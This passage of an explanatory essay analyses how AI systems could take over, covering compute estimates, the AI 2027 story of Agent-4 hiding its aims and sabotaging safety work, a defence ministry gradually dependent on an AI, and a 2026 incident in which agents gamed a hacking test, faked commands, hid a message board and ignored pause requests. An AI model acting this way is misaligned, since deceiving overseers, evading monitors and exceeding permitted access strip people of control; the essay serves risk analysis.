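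The critic also thought Karnofsky had left out governments. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so a state would probably help pay for them and want military uses in return. Its rivals might try to steal the system or attack the data centres. State involvement makes a quiet build-up by a private company less likely, but it could also make it easier for AIs to gain a headquarters, because a government that feared attack might itself build fortified sites with their own power supplies and fill them with AI systems. The critic concluded that a takeover remained plausible and did not require hundreds of millions of copies.

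### What has changed since 2022

Training runs are growing faster than Karnofsky's scenario requires. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which produced Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A run of 10³⁰ would be 2,000 times larger, a size that training runs would reach by 2036 if they doubled every year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run of 10³⁰ would come in about 2030.

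The supply of computing power has grown too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide. An AI that controlled all of OpenAI's machines would therefore have had about a tenth of the total, and an escaped AI would have had many other computers to run on.

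The cost of running an AI at any fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level. But the first human-level AI would be a frontier model, and those tend to be expensive to run. Its developer might be able to afford relatively few copies at first and many more a year or two later, which would give people some time to notice problems.

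The most careful count for existing systems is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025. It divides the amount of text GPT-5 generated each day by two different measures of how much a person would need to generate to do a day's work. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy gives a broadly similar answer. OpenAI's computers could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day, which by his figure is enough for 1.2 million copies working around the clock, equivalent to about 3.5 million people working eight-hour days. Forecasts for more capable systems include AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which is quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

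| Estimate | Computers used | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that trained the first human-level AI, about 2036 | 300 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI | Those OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | 7 million workers (90% range: 400,000 to about 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Aschenbrenner | Those available when AGI arrives | Perhaps 100 million human equivalents |

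The 7 million could do only the tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents has since grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI kept pace and each task needed no more computing than before, the figure would now be about 32 million. The number of AI workers is therefore ahead of Karnofsky's schedule, but they still lack the human-level ability across a whole job that he assumed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

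### Whether other AIs are running

Around 2025, AI researchers and former US officials met in Washington to play out a scenario based on AI 2027. The AI in the game went conspicuously rogue, and the players agreed to unplug every server in the world. They still lost, because the shutdown took months and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players thought it would rebuild its power somehow.

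One of them argued in 2026 that the shutdown had also removed the AI systems that might have competed with the fugitive. In this player's view, whether a single rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity depends heavily on whether it faces other capable AIs. It could wait, turn people against each other or build a secret base if it faced only humans, but the outcome is much less clear if other capable AIs oppose it.

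The game is weak evidence about what would happen, because the result came from the players' own beliefs about superintelligence. Still, it shows that switching everything off in an emergency helps if the shutdown reaches every copy, but leaves a single missed copy without rivals.

Paul Christiano's optimistic "strategy-stealing assumption" holds that if people have AI systems that reliably share their aims, those systems can copy any strategy a rogue AI uses, so the side with more resources should usually win. The player from Washington doubts that people could use this advantage safely. Systems that only carry out simple, predictable orders might lose to an opponent acting at superhuman speed, but letting AI run the whole war effort would give it great power that people were fighting to keep.

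Karnofsky argues that many AI systems controlled by many people create no balance of power if the systems share goals that people don't and are willing to work together. Copies of one model are the most likely to do so, because they have the same training. Another company's model would probably be a greater threat to a rogue copy, though companies use similar methods and might produce models with similar faults.

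### Can thinking replace trial and error?

Both versions of the sudden seizure depend on how much an AI could accomplish by thinking. Suppose a human team takes ten years to develop a technology, with eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about three days but still have to wait two years for the experiments. The dispute is about how much an AI could shorten those two years.

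Yudkowsky and Soares think the delays from running experiments could shrink a great deal. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that a good enough thinker can often find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with many quick ones, or design a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers equipped GPS satellites to keep time whether or not Einstein's theory of relativity was right, so they did not have to settle the question before launch. People who build space probes cannot fix them by trial and error, so they put much more effort into getting them right the first time. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, after better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in its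 last two years.

AI also makes some kinds of trial and error cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that testing 10,000 solutions to a hard scientific problem was almost always too expensive in the past. An AI that can make that many attempts could be worth using even if each had only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. An AI could also run physical experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment.

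The opposing argument is that some steps take time no matter how clever the designer is. An exchange in Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket. A million AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could design one much sooner, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts, though it also predicts strong incentives to remove the delays.

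Yudkowsky and Soares's examples fit this view fairly well. The genome project took 13 years instead of 15, and it sped up its measurements without skipping them. Space engineers rely on parts that others have tested for decades, and they still lose probes to simple mistakes, as NASA did in 1999 when two teams used different units. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, but he spent much of his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Thought alone seems to achieve the most where the laws are simple and good measurements already exist, which is much less true of factories, living things and frightened populations.

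A secret takeover would be especially hard for an AI that needs practice. Yudkowsky stresses that people must get the first dangerous system right because they may have no second chance. The AI would have the same problem, since it could not rehearse an attack on the whole world without warning everyone, and a failed first attempt would probably turn people against it. It could practise parts of the plan in legitimate jobs, such as running laboratories or defending networks, but nobody has practised the whole plan. The reactions of billions of people are among the things a simulation would be most likely to get wrong.

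On this evidence, better thinking could probably greatly reduce the need for experiments but not remove it. An almost instant victory is therefore much less plausible than a plan that takes months or years and uses many ordinary laboratories and factories, each of which gives people a chance to discover it.

### Whether a decisive lead is attainable

Much recent work on decisive strategic advantage concerns countries, but an AI would face the same obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI will produce new weapons, possibly including cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate. It quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

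*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that a very advanced AI might overwhelm opponents who had today's systems but still fail against opponents whose AI was only slightly less advanced. A short lead would be enough only if each improvement made the next one come faster. The blogger pimpale considers this unlikely with current methods, because language models take a long time to train. On that view, several projects would probably become superintelligent over months or years, without one pulling far ahead. No company appears to be far ahead in hardware either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s and OpenAI had 1.7 million.

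Nuclear retaliation is another obstacle. An attacker has to destroy the victim's weapons, remove the leaders who could order their use, or be able to endure the response. The threat of retaliation could deter even an AI with no population to protect, as long as it relied on human power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war would destroy.

In the early Cold War, only the United States had atomic weapons it could readily use. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that changed, but the United States never did, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths an attack would cause. For this reason, pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. A misaligned AI might not share Eisenhower's reluctance, so it could seize power with a lead that a democracy would not use.

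Rivals could also attack first. *Against racing to AGI* warns that countries afraid of falling behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. The threat of attack would restrain a government with a visible lead. An AI preparing in secret would avoid this threat, but it would have to do without the budgets, factories and armies that a government can use openly.

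## Scenarios of control gained through institutions

People might put an AI in charge of budgets, factories and armies one task at a time, because each transfer saved money or lives. The AI would then not have to prepare in secret. The bankers of Bengal and the German conservatives knew they were bargaining with someone ambitious, but people handing tasks to an AI might think they were only buying better software.

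### How delegation turns into dependence

In one hypothetical scenario, a company has ten engineers who write software and check each other's work. The company gives some of the coding to an AI system, which does it quickly and cheaply. Within a year or two, managers have set prices, deadlines and hiring plans around the system's speed. They could still stop using it, but they would miss deadlines and lose customers.

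The company then starts to lose its ability to check the system. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts in security, investigation and AI safety about how people might detect a loss of control. It finds that as AI agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give.

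Skills can fade too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The fall took only a few months, though the study was observational, so something else may have caused part of it. The software company would lose more skills once its experienced engineers retired, because the AI would have taken the simple jobs on which beginners used to learn.

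Competition makes it hard to turn back. Suppose the ten engineers can carefully check 100 changes to the software a day, while the AI can write 1,000. If the company checks every change, it can release only 100 a day. A rival with the same staff that checks one change in ten can release all 1,000. If customers prefer the faster product and forgive an occasional failure, the careful company loses business, even if every engineer in both companies thinks the rival is reckless. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen throughout society. They expect that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their positions to people who don't.

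Competition does not always lead institutions to replace people with automated systems. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical journey, but regulators still require two pilots in a large passenger jet, so no airline can undercut the others by removing one. However, such a rule works only if a regulator has power over all the competitors, and no regulator has that power over rival armies.

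At the end of this process, people may keep all their titles and legal powers. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026) argues that each decision to delegate can be rational, even though together these decisions separate people's formal authority from their effective control. A practical test of effective control is whether a manager could reject the AI system's recommendation, choose something else, and find people able to carry it out.

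### A worked example in a defence ministry

Bollinger and colleagues describe a threat model they call institutional compromise, in which an organisation gives an AI agent access to powerful systems and the agent misuses or mishandles that access. In their hypothetical example, a defence ministry buys an AI system to manage military supplies and connects it to the databases and tools for stock, purchasing, transport and budgets. Because of economic and geopolitical pressure, the ministry deploys the system quickly, with little testing.

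The system pursues its assigned efficiency targets and starts to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats. Some of its purchases depart from what commanders want. When officials ask why, its explanations satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding alone. Over six months the armed forces come to depend on its arrangements, and overriding it would disrupt deliveries. Then a shortage occurs during fighting, and commanders discover that important forward positions lack supplies, but they cannot undo the new arrangements in time.

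Bollinger and colleagues say that the AI in this example is trying to succeed at its task, not to gain power, and that the harm comes from the gap between its targets and the ministry's interests. Such a system could mislead officials without any plan to deceive them. If its training rewarded explanations that reviewers accepted, it could learn to produce acceptable explanations whether or not they were complete.

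The ministry would struggle to notice the problem because security staff look for intruders, and the system has permission for everything it touches. Someone would have to judge whether thousands of individually reasonable decisions still served the ministry's purposes. Outsiders might see some signs in public records, such as purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers or repeated contract changes that widened the system's role. But the most useful evidence would come from comparing the system's recommendations with what commanders intended, and the records needed for that would be inside the ministry.

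Bollinger and colleagues say that this scenario requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's cloud computing division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, not the AI. The incident shows that an agent with too much access can do damage while working on an ordinary task. It is weaker evidence for six months of unnoticed drift, because people notice an outage immediately. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory and note that nobody has confirmed a real case to test it against.

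The ministry's disaster would not be an AI takeover, since the ministry could still switch the system off and rebuild its old methods, at great cost. But a misaligned AI with long-term aims could, in the same job, favour suppliers that depended on it or make itself harder to replace. Its first six months might look just like those of the system that pursued only its targets.

### Patient power-seeking in "AI 2027"

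*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known story of an AI that deliberately uses this route. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research while a Chinese rival stays a few months behind. The story splits at one decision into two endings, and AI systems take over in the "race" ending.

By September 2027 OpenBrain's system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Its training rewarded success far more than honesty, and it has developed its own aims of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down. It does not try to escape, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it looks obedient. The company has also put it in charge of cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company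 and government representatives must then decide whether to stop using it.

| Time in the story | What the AI systems do | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 hides its aims while designing its successor | A 6–4 committee vote to keep using it |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, built to protect Agent-4's interests, helps design the system that monitors it | Permission to run it, then more autonomy |
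| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials, members of Congress and military leaders | Secrets, trust and hours of daily conversation |
| 2028 | Agent-5 enters the armed forces and runs new industrial zones | Military authority, trillions of dollars and factory labour |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with a joint successor | A peace treaty and land for more factories |
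| 2030 | The joint successor kills almost everyone | Nothing that robots cannot supply |

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it judges this too risky because people might still be able to shut it down. It breaks rules only when it is almost certain that nobody will catch it. In 2028 it uses workers' phones and glasses to tell them how to build each part of its factories, much as Cotra and Lee imagined. Its successor attacks only after robots can do everything those workers did. *AI 2027* therefore agrees with AI Impacts that killing people early would be a mistake for an AI.

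Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately did not give the AIs in their story the ability to talk anyone into anything. They argue that the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe and are afraid of losing to China. This is plausible for the officials' decisions, but other parts of the story require far greater abilities. Agent-4 has to give its successor exactly the aims it wants, which no human developer can yet do, and hundreds of thousands of copies have to keep this secret.

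The scenario's robots are another weak point. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million a month. Counterpoint's figures for the first nine months of 2026 average about 4,200 humanoid robots a month, so output would have to double roughly every three months for two years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the scenario includes other kinds of robot and converts existing factories to make them. Still, if Lee is right that good, repairable robots are decades away, the AI would need human labour for much longer than two years. That would give people more time to discover its aims, but also more time to become dependent on it.

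The outcome also depends on very few people. If two members of the committee had changed their votes, it would have voted 6–4 to stop. In the other ending, which starts from that choice, OpenBrain slows down and builds systems whose aims it can control, and the committee ends up in charge of them, as one of the scenario's creators explained to Lawfare. That would avoid an AI takeover but leave a handful of people with enormous power.

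The team now notes that when it published, 2027 was its single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later, so the dates were never a firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five, says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepts that each added detail makes the whole less likely. The story is best read as showing that a takeover could consist almost entirely of steps that somebody approved.

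### Rival factions with AI advisers

Human factions might also bring AI systems into their conflicts. In Kokotajlo's sketch of AI advisers that become rulers, only one faction has such advisers. He adds that they might not need new physical technology, and that better software for flying drones, analysing intelligence, attacking computer networks and spreading propaganda might be enough.

A later essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, for which he talked to Kokotajlo and others, imagines both the United States and China relying on AI advisers. Alexander compares this to how Europeans gained land in North America. A Native American leader who was losing a war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the opposing leader would then turn to the French to keep up. After enough of these bargains, one European power or another controlled everything. In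 Alexander's telling, everyone could see this happening, but they could not coordinate well enough to stop it. The United States and China might likewise each use AI systems in a few key areas to gain an advantage, and put off asking what the systems' aims are.

An AI adviser could become a ruler in small steps. At first, a general asks the AI for several plans and picks one. As the war speeds up, he has time to read only the plan it recommends. Copies of the AI also write the orders, report the results and estimate what the enemy will do next, so he has no independent way to judge its advice. If he ignores the advice and loses a battle, his officers will blame him. After the war he still gives the orders, but the AI drafts them, and he no longer knows how to govern without it.

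The advisers in these stories have aims of their own, unlike the supply system in the defence ministry. Alexander reports Kokotajlo's view that AI systems might naturally divide into factions by company, with all copies of a model on the same side. These factions might protect people for selfish reasons, because a rule that let the strong rob the weak could one day be used against any of them. Kokotajlo thought there was only about a 5% chance that misaligned AIs would control most of the economy but keep something like democracy and property rights for this reason.

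Like the comparison with Mexico, this one leaves out that people own the computers. A general who became suspicious could turn off his AI adviser, though he would hesitate to do so in the middle of a war if the enemy's adviser was still running.

### Disempowerment without a power-seeker

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI wants power and no group of AIs conspires. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well only because they could not function without people. Companies needed workers and customers. Governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they had reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If machines did all of this work better and more cheaply, those reasons would disappear.

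Each change would make the others harder to resist. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies instead of wages would lose little if citizens were unemployed or unhappy, but a lot if an AI company left. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and voters, so elections could continue on schedule but have less and less effect on policy.

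Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of this idea, since a government funded by oil also needs little from its citizens' work. These countries have been less democratic on average, though political scientists dispute how much of the difference is due to oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when rulers lose one reason to care about the public. But Norway still needed its citizens to work as teachers, engineers and soldiers, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which governments would not need people for such jobs.

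A common objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them and help them organise. They might, which is a reason to expect less disempowerment from loyal AI than from misaligned AI. However, many of the most powerful systems would serve companies and ministries, and serving a company faithfully could include helping it replace its staff.

This scenario is a borderline case of AI takeover. People knowingly grant each piece of control, but nobody agrees to the total, and possibly no AI controls the result. Decisions could come out of competition among thousands of AI systems, each doing what its owner asked. If that counted as a takeover, the word would apply to any process that no person could stop, including many market crashes. "Disempowerment", the term Bales uses, is clearer.

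Tests for scheming or hidden aims could protect people from Agent-4, but every system in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might pass them. A misaligned AI would also find it much easier to take over a society that had already stopped running its own affairs.

### How much people have delegated so far

AI companies have gone furthest in delegating their own work to AI. Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Delegating this work also speeds up the development of the next model. The 90% figure does not measure who decides what to build or release. A better measure of dependence would be how much of the code a human engineer has read and understood, or how long the company could keep working without the models.

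Governments have mostly used AI to assist officials. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would end corruption in government contracts. The appointment was largely symbolic because the decree made Rama responsible for the system, but it shows that a politician can present a transfer of authority to AI as a remedy for public distrust of officials.

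In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. A launch of that size shows how fast an army can adopt a tool, but writing reports with a chatbot is very different from letting it command troops. The closest known case to delegated military judgement is an Israeli system named Lavender. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and an intelligence officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, a human still approved every strike but could hardly have checked the system's reasoning.

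These cases clearly show the early steps of the mechanism, at least in companies. None shows an institution trying and failing to take a task back from AI. Such evidence would be the most worrying, but it would be hard to obtain without asking institutions to stop using their systems for a while.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should ever hand over major decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect people to give authority to superintelligent systems without disaster, and think this would often be the right choice. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. Proponents say that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational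 or even unethical.

Mills relied on unnamed people for the views inside the company, but quoted past remarks by its head, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

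Executives at other companies had already attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving up self-determination would bring greater efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted limits on the second kind, including on AI that helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision.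 Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task, since letting a computer drive a taxi doesn't take away anyone's ability to govern. But the defence ministry in Bollinger and colleagues' example only ever delegated tasks, such as ordering parts and planning deliveries, and together those tasks determined which soldiers had ammunition. A society that rejects rule by AI on principle could still end up with it by delegating one task after another. Amodei's exception for AI development addresses the most dangerous case, but whether it makes any difference depends on how much supervision people can still give when models write most of the code.

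The dispute also revealed that people in the industry expect a handover, including some who do not want one. Dean Ball, a senior figure at OpenAI, calls this a "silent consensus", and The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative. Nobody has measured how common this view is. Where it is common, it could help bring about a handover, much as a coup can succeed because officers join the side they expect to win. An engineer who thinks a handover is certain has little reason to risk his job by delaying it.

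### Which checks would still work

The main objection to all these scenarios is that institutions are subject to checks. Auditors inspect them, courts hear complaints, competitors exploit their mistakes, and voters can replace governments. These checks have exposed many failures of human organisations. But they were designed for organisations whose members make different mistakes and tell different lies, and they would be less effective if everyone relied on similar AI systems.

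An audit is useful only if the auditor can see what the other party missed. Suppose a ministry's AI makes 100 seriously bad purchases in a year. An auditor who catches 90% of them leaves ten. If the auditor uses a similar model that shares half of the first system's blind spots, it will miss 50 of the purchases and catch 90% of the other 50, which leaves 55 undetected. Models do share blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the two systems were misaligned and deliberately covered for each other, the auditor might catch none of the bad purchases.

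Auditors could avoid this by checking the world directly, for example by counting the shells in a warehouse without asking any AI how many there should be. An institution could also run for a week each year without its AI system, which would show whether staff still know how to do the work and would keep them in practice. These checks are slow and cost money, so competition would pressure institutions to drop them.

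Courts have more trouble when no single decision caused the harm. Fortunato notes that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, while damage from AI agents may result from thousands of interactions. Courts also have to trust somebody's records. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon, because the law presumed that computers worked properly. In 2019, after a group of the victims obtained the supplier's internal records of known errors, a judge finally ruled that the early system had been far from reliable. A court can therefore still correct an institution that relies on AI if it can get evidence from outside the system and find people who can explain it. Making whoever deploys an AI pay for the harm it does, without requiring proof of fault,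 would spare victims from tracing the cause.

Competition works best against failures that customers notice. A company whose agents keep deleting its customers' data will lose those customers. But competition would not discourage a slow loss of human skill, and it rewards faster delegation. Rivals that rent the same model would also share its hidden faults. Competition among the companies that make the models offers more protection, because a different model might recognise what the first was doing. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system recognises it but makes a deal with Agent-5 at people's expense. That outcome depends on both systems being misaligned. If even one reliably served people, it would have strong reason to warn them about the other.

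Elections would remain useful for as long as a new government could act differently from the old one. A new minister would have few choices if nobody left at the ministry could work without its supply system. Voters could achieve much more earlier, while experienced staff were still there, by electing a government that required every company or ministry doing critical work to keep enough skilled people to run it by hand. Like the rule about two pilots, such a law would prevent careful organizations from being put at a disadvantage, because no competitor could gain by ignoring it. Rival countries would need a treaty to get the same protection, with inspectors who could verify compliance without relying on the AI systems they were inspecting.

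## How attempts fail and gains are lost

An AI that tried to take power could fail even if nobody had prepared for it, because it would depend on computers, helpers and copies of itself, any of which might be unreliable. It could also win control of a company or a government and then lose it. The table lists six ways an attempt could fail. They overlap. For example, people often discover a plan early because a helper changes sides.

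| What goes wrong | What would reveal it | Who could act | How the AI might recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People discover the plan early | Security alerts, odd spending, complaints from victims | The developer, its customers, the police | Carry on with parts of the plan that nobody has found |
| Helpers defect | A confession or a tip | Prosecutors, who can offer pardons | Replace the helpers or discredit them |
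| It loses computing or electricity | Copies stop running | Cloud companies, utilities, governments | Run fewer copies elsewhere |
| Another AI opposes it | That AI's warnings, or damage from a clash | Whoever runs the other AI | Offer the other AI a share of the gains |
| Copies or successors have other aims | Copies that refuse orders or undo each other's work | Developers who compare them | Settle on a shared goal, or shut out the dissenters |
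| It cannot consolidate its power | Strikes and ignored orders | Workers, officials, soldiers | Offer people better terms, or replace them with machines |

### What went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a hacking test rather than take power, but they ran into several of these problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left the first note for the others on 12 May. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Their staff fixed the known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July.

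Hugging Face, the victim, exposed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, after the company had detected it largely with its own AI. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but an alarm is easier to design for an attack that has already happened.

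Later attempts may be harder to detect. Cotra, one of the independent investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pretended to run one command while running another in about 7% of the transcripts the team studied. The team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate transcripts only on its second-to-last day. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and their tricks were fairly obvious, but an AI trying to fool people could take more care.

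Human plotters who lose their nerve often warn somebody. In 1605 someone probably close to the Gunpowder Plot sent Lord Monteagle an anonymous letter warning him to stay away from the English Parliament, and the search that followed found Guy Fawkes with barrels of gunpowder. AI agents can defect too. Some that read the message board called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop the others from moving private data. But OpenAI mentions none that alerted a person. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. An AI would have trouble relying on such copies to carry out a plan, but people couldn't count on them to report it either.

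An AI would also need its successors to share its aims. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the incident, in which models could break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. An older model that counted on Astra's help would not have received it, at least in that test. But Astra's restraint may not extend far beyond situations that resemble the incident, since it often tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in the British AI Security Institute's simulations.

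OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned the computers they ran on. It halted the tests and locked away the trained model behind most of the attack. Governments can also make a company withdraw a model. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) recounts how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to pull its most advanced models from public use. Neither measure would stop a copy already running on somebody else's machines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how the world would shut down such a copy as an open research question.

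The agents never controlled anything they had to govern, so the incident provides no evidence about consolidation. The Islamic State's history is more useful. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, a city of more than a million people, from a much larger Iraqi force, and went on to rule several million people. Its success alarmed governments and militias that agreed on little else, and they took its last town in March 2019. An AI that openly seized one country might unite its enemies in the same way.

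### The arithmetic of stages

A takeover plan can be likely to fail even if each of its steps is likely to succeed. Suppose an AI must do five things to take power: avoid discovery, gather resources, win helpers, overcome opposition and consolidate its power. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

The answer depends on how one divides the plan. Someone who split the same plan into ten stages and gave each an 80% chance of success would get an overall chance of 11%.

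It is also doubtful that the stages are independent, because a government careless enough to miss the early ones would probably handle the later ones badly too. Suppose people are equally likely to be careless or careful, and the AI has a 95% chance of completing each stage against careless people and a 65% chance against careful ones. Its average chance at each stage is still 80%, but its chance of completing all five is 77% against careless people and 12% against careful ones, which averages about 44%.

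Alternative routes raise the figure further. If the AI has two independent ways to complete each stage, each with an 80% chance, a stage fails only when both do, which happens 4% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds about 82% of the time. This assumes the AI can always try the second way after the first fails. If half of first failures expose the AI and end the plan, the figure drops to 53%.

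### Repeated attempts

A failed attempt may not be the last, since other copies, later models or other companies' systems could try again. Suppose that the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and 19 more follow if it fails:

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt's chance | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Halves it | Just under 10% |
| Raises it by a tenth | 96% |

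In the first row, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. In the second, each attempt's chance of success is half the one before (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on), so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays just under 10% however many follow. In the third, the 20th attempt alone has a 31% chance of success.

These numbers, like those for the five stages, are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real chances. But they show that the number of attempts can matter less than whether people or AI systems learn more from each failure.

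### Whether a failure would warn people

Researchers call an alarming but limited AI incident a warning shot. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that such incidents are more useful if they come early, when people can control them more easily and have more time to study them. Hoefer, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), writes that people can dismiss one strange event as a fluke, but a collection of them starts to show which safeguards keep failing.

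For years, officials mostly treated the danger as hypothetical. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts thought policymakers would act only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". The events of 2026 partly tested this idea.

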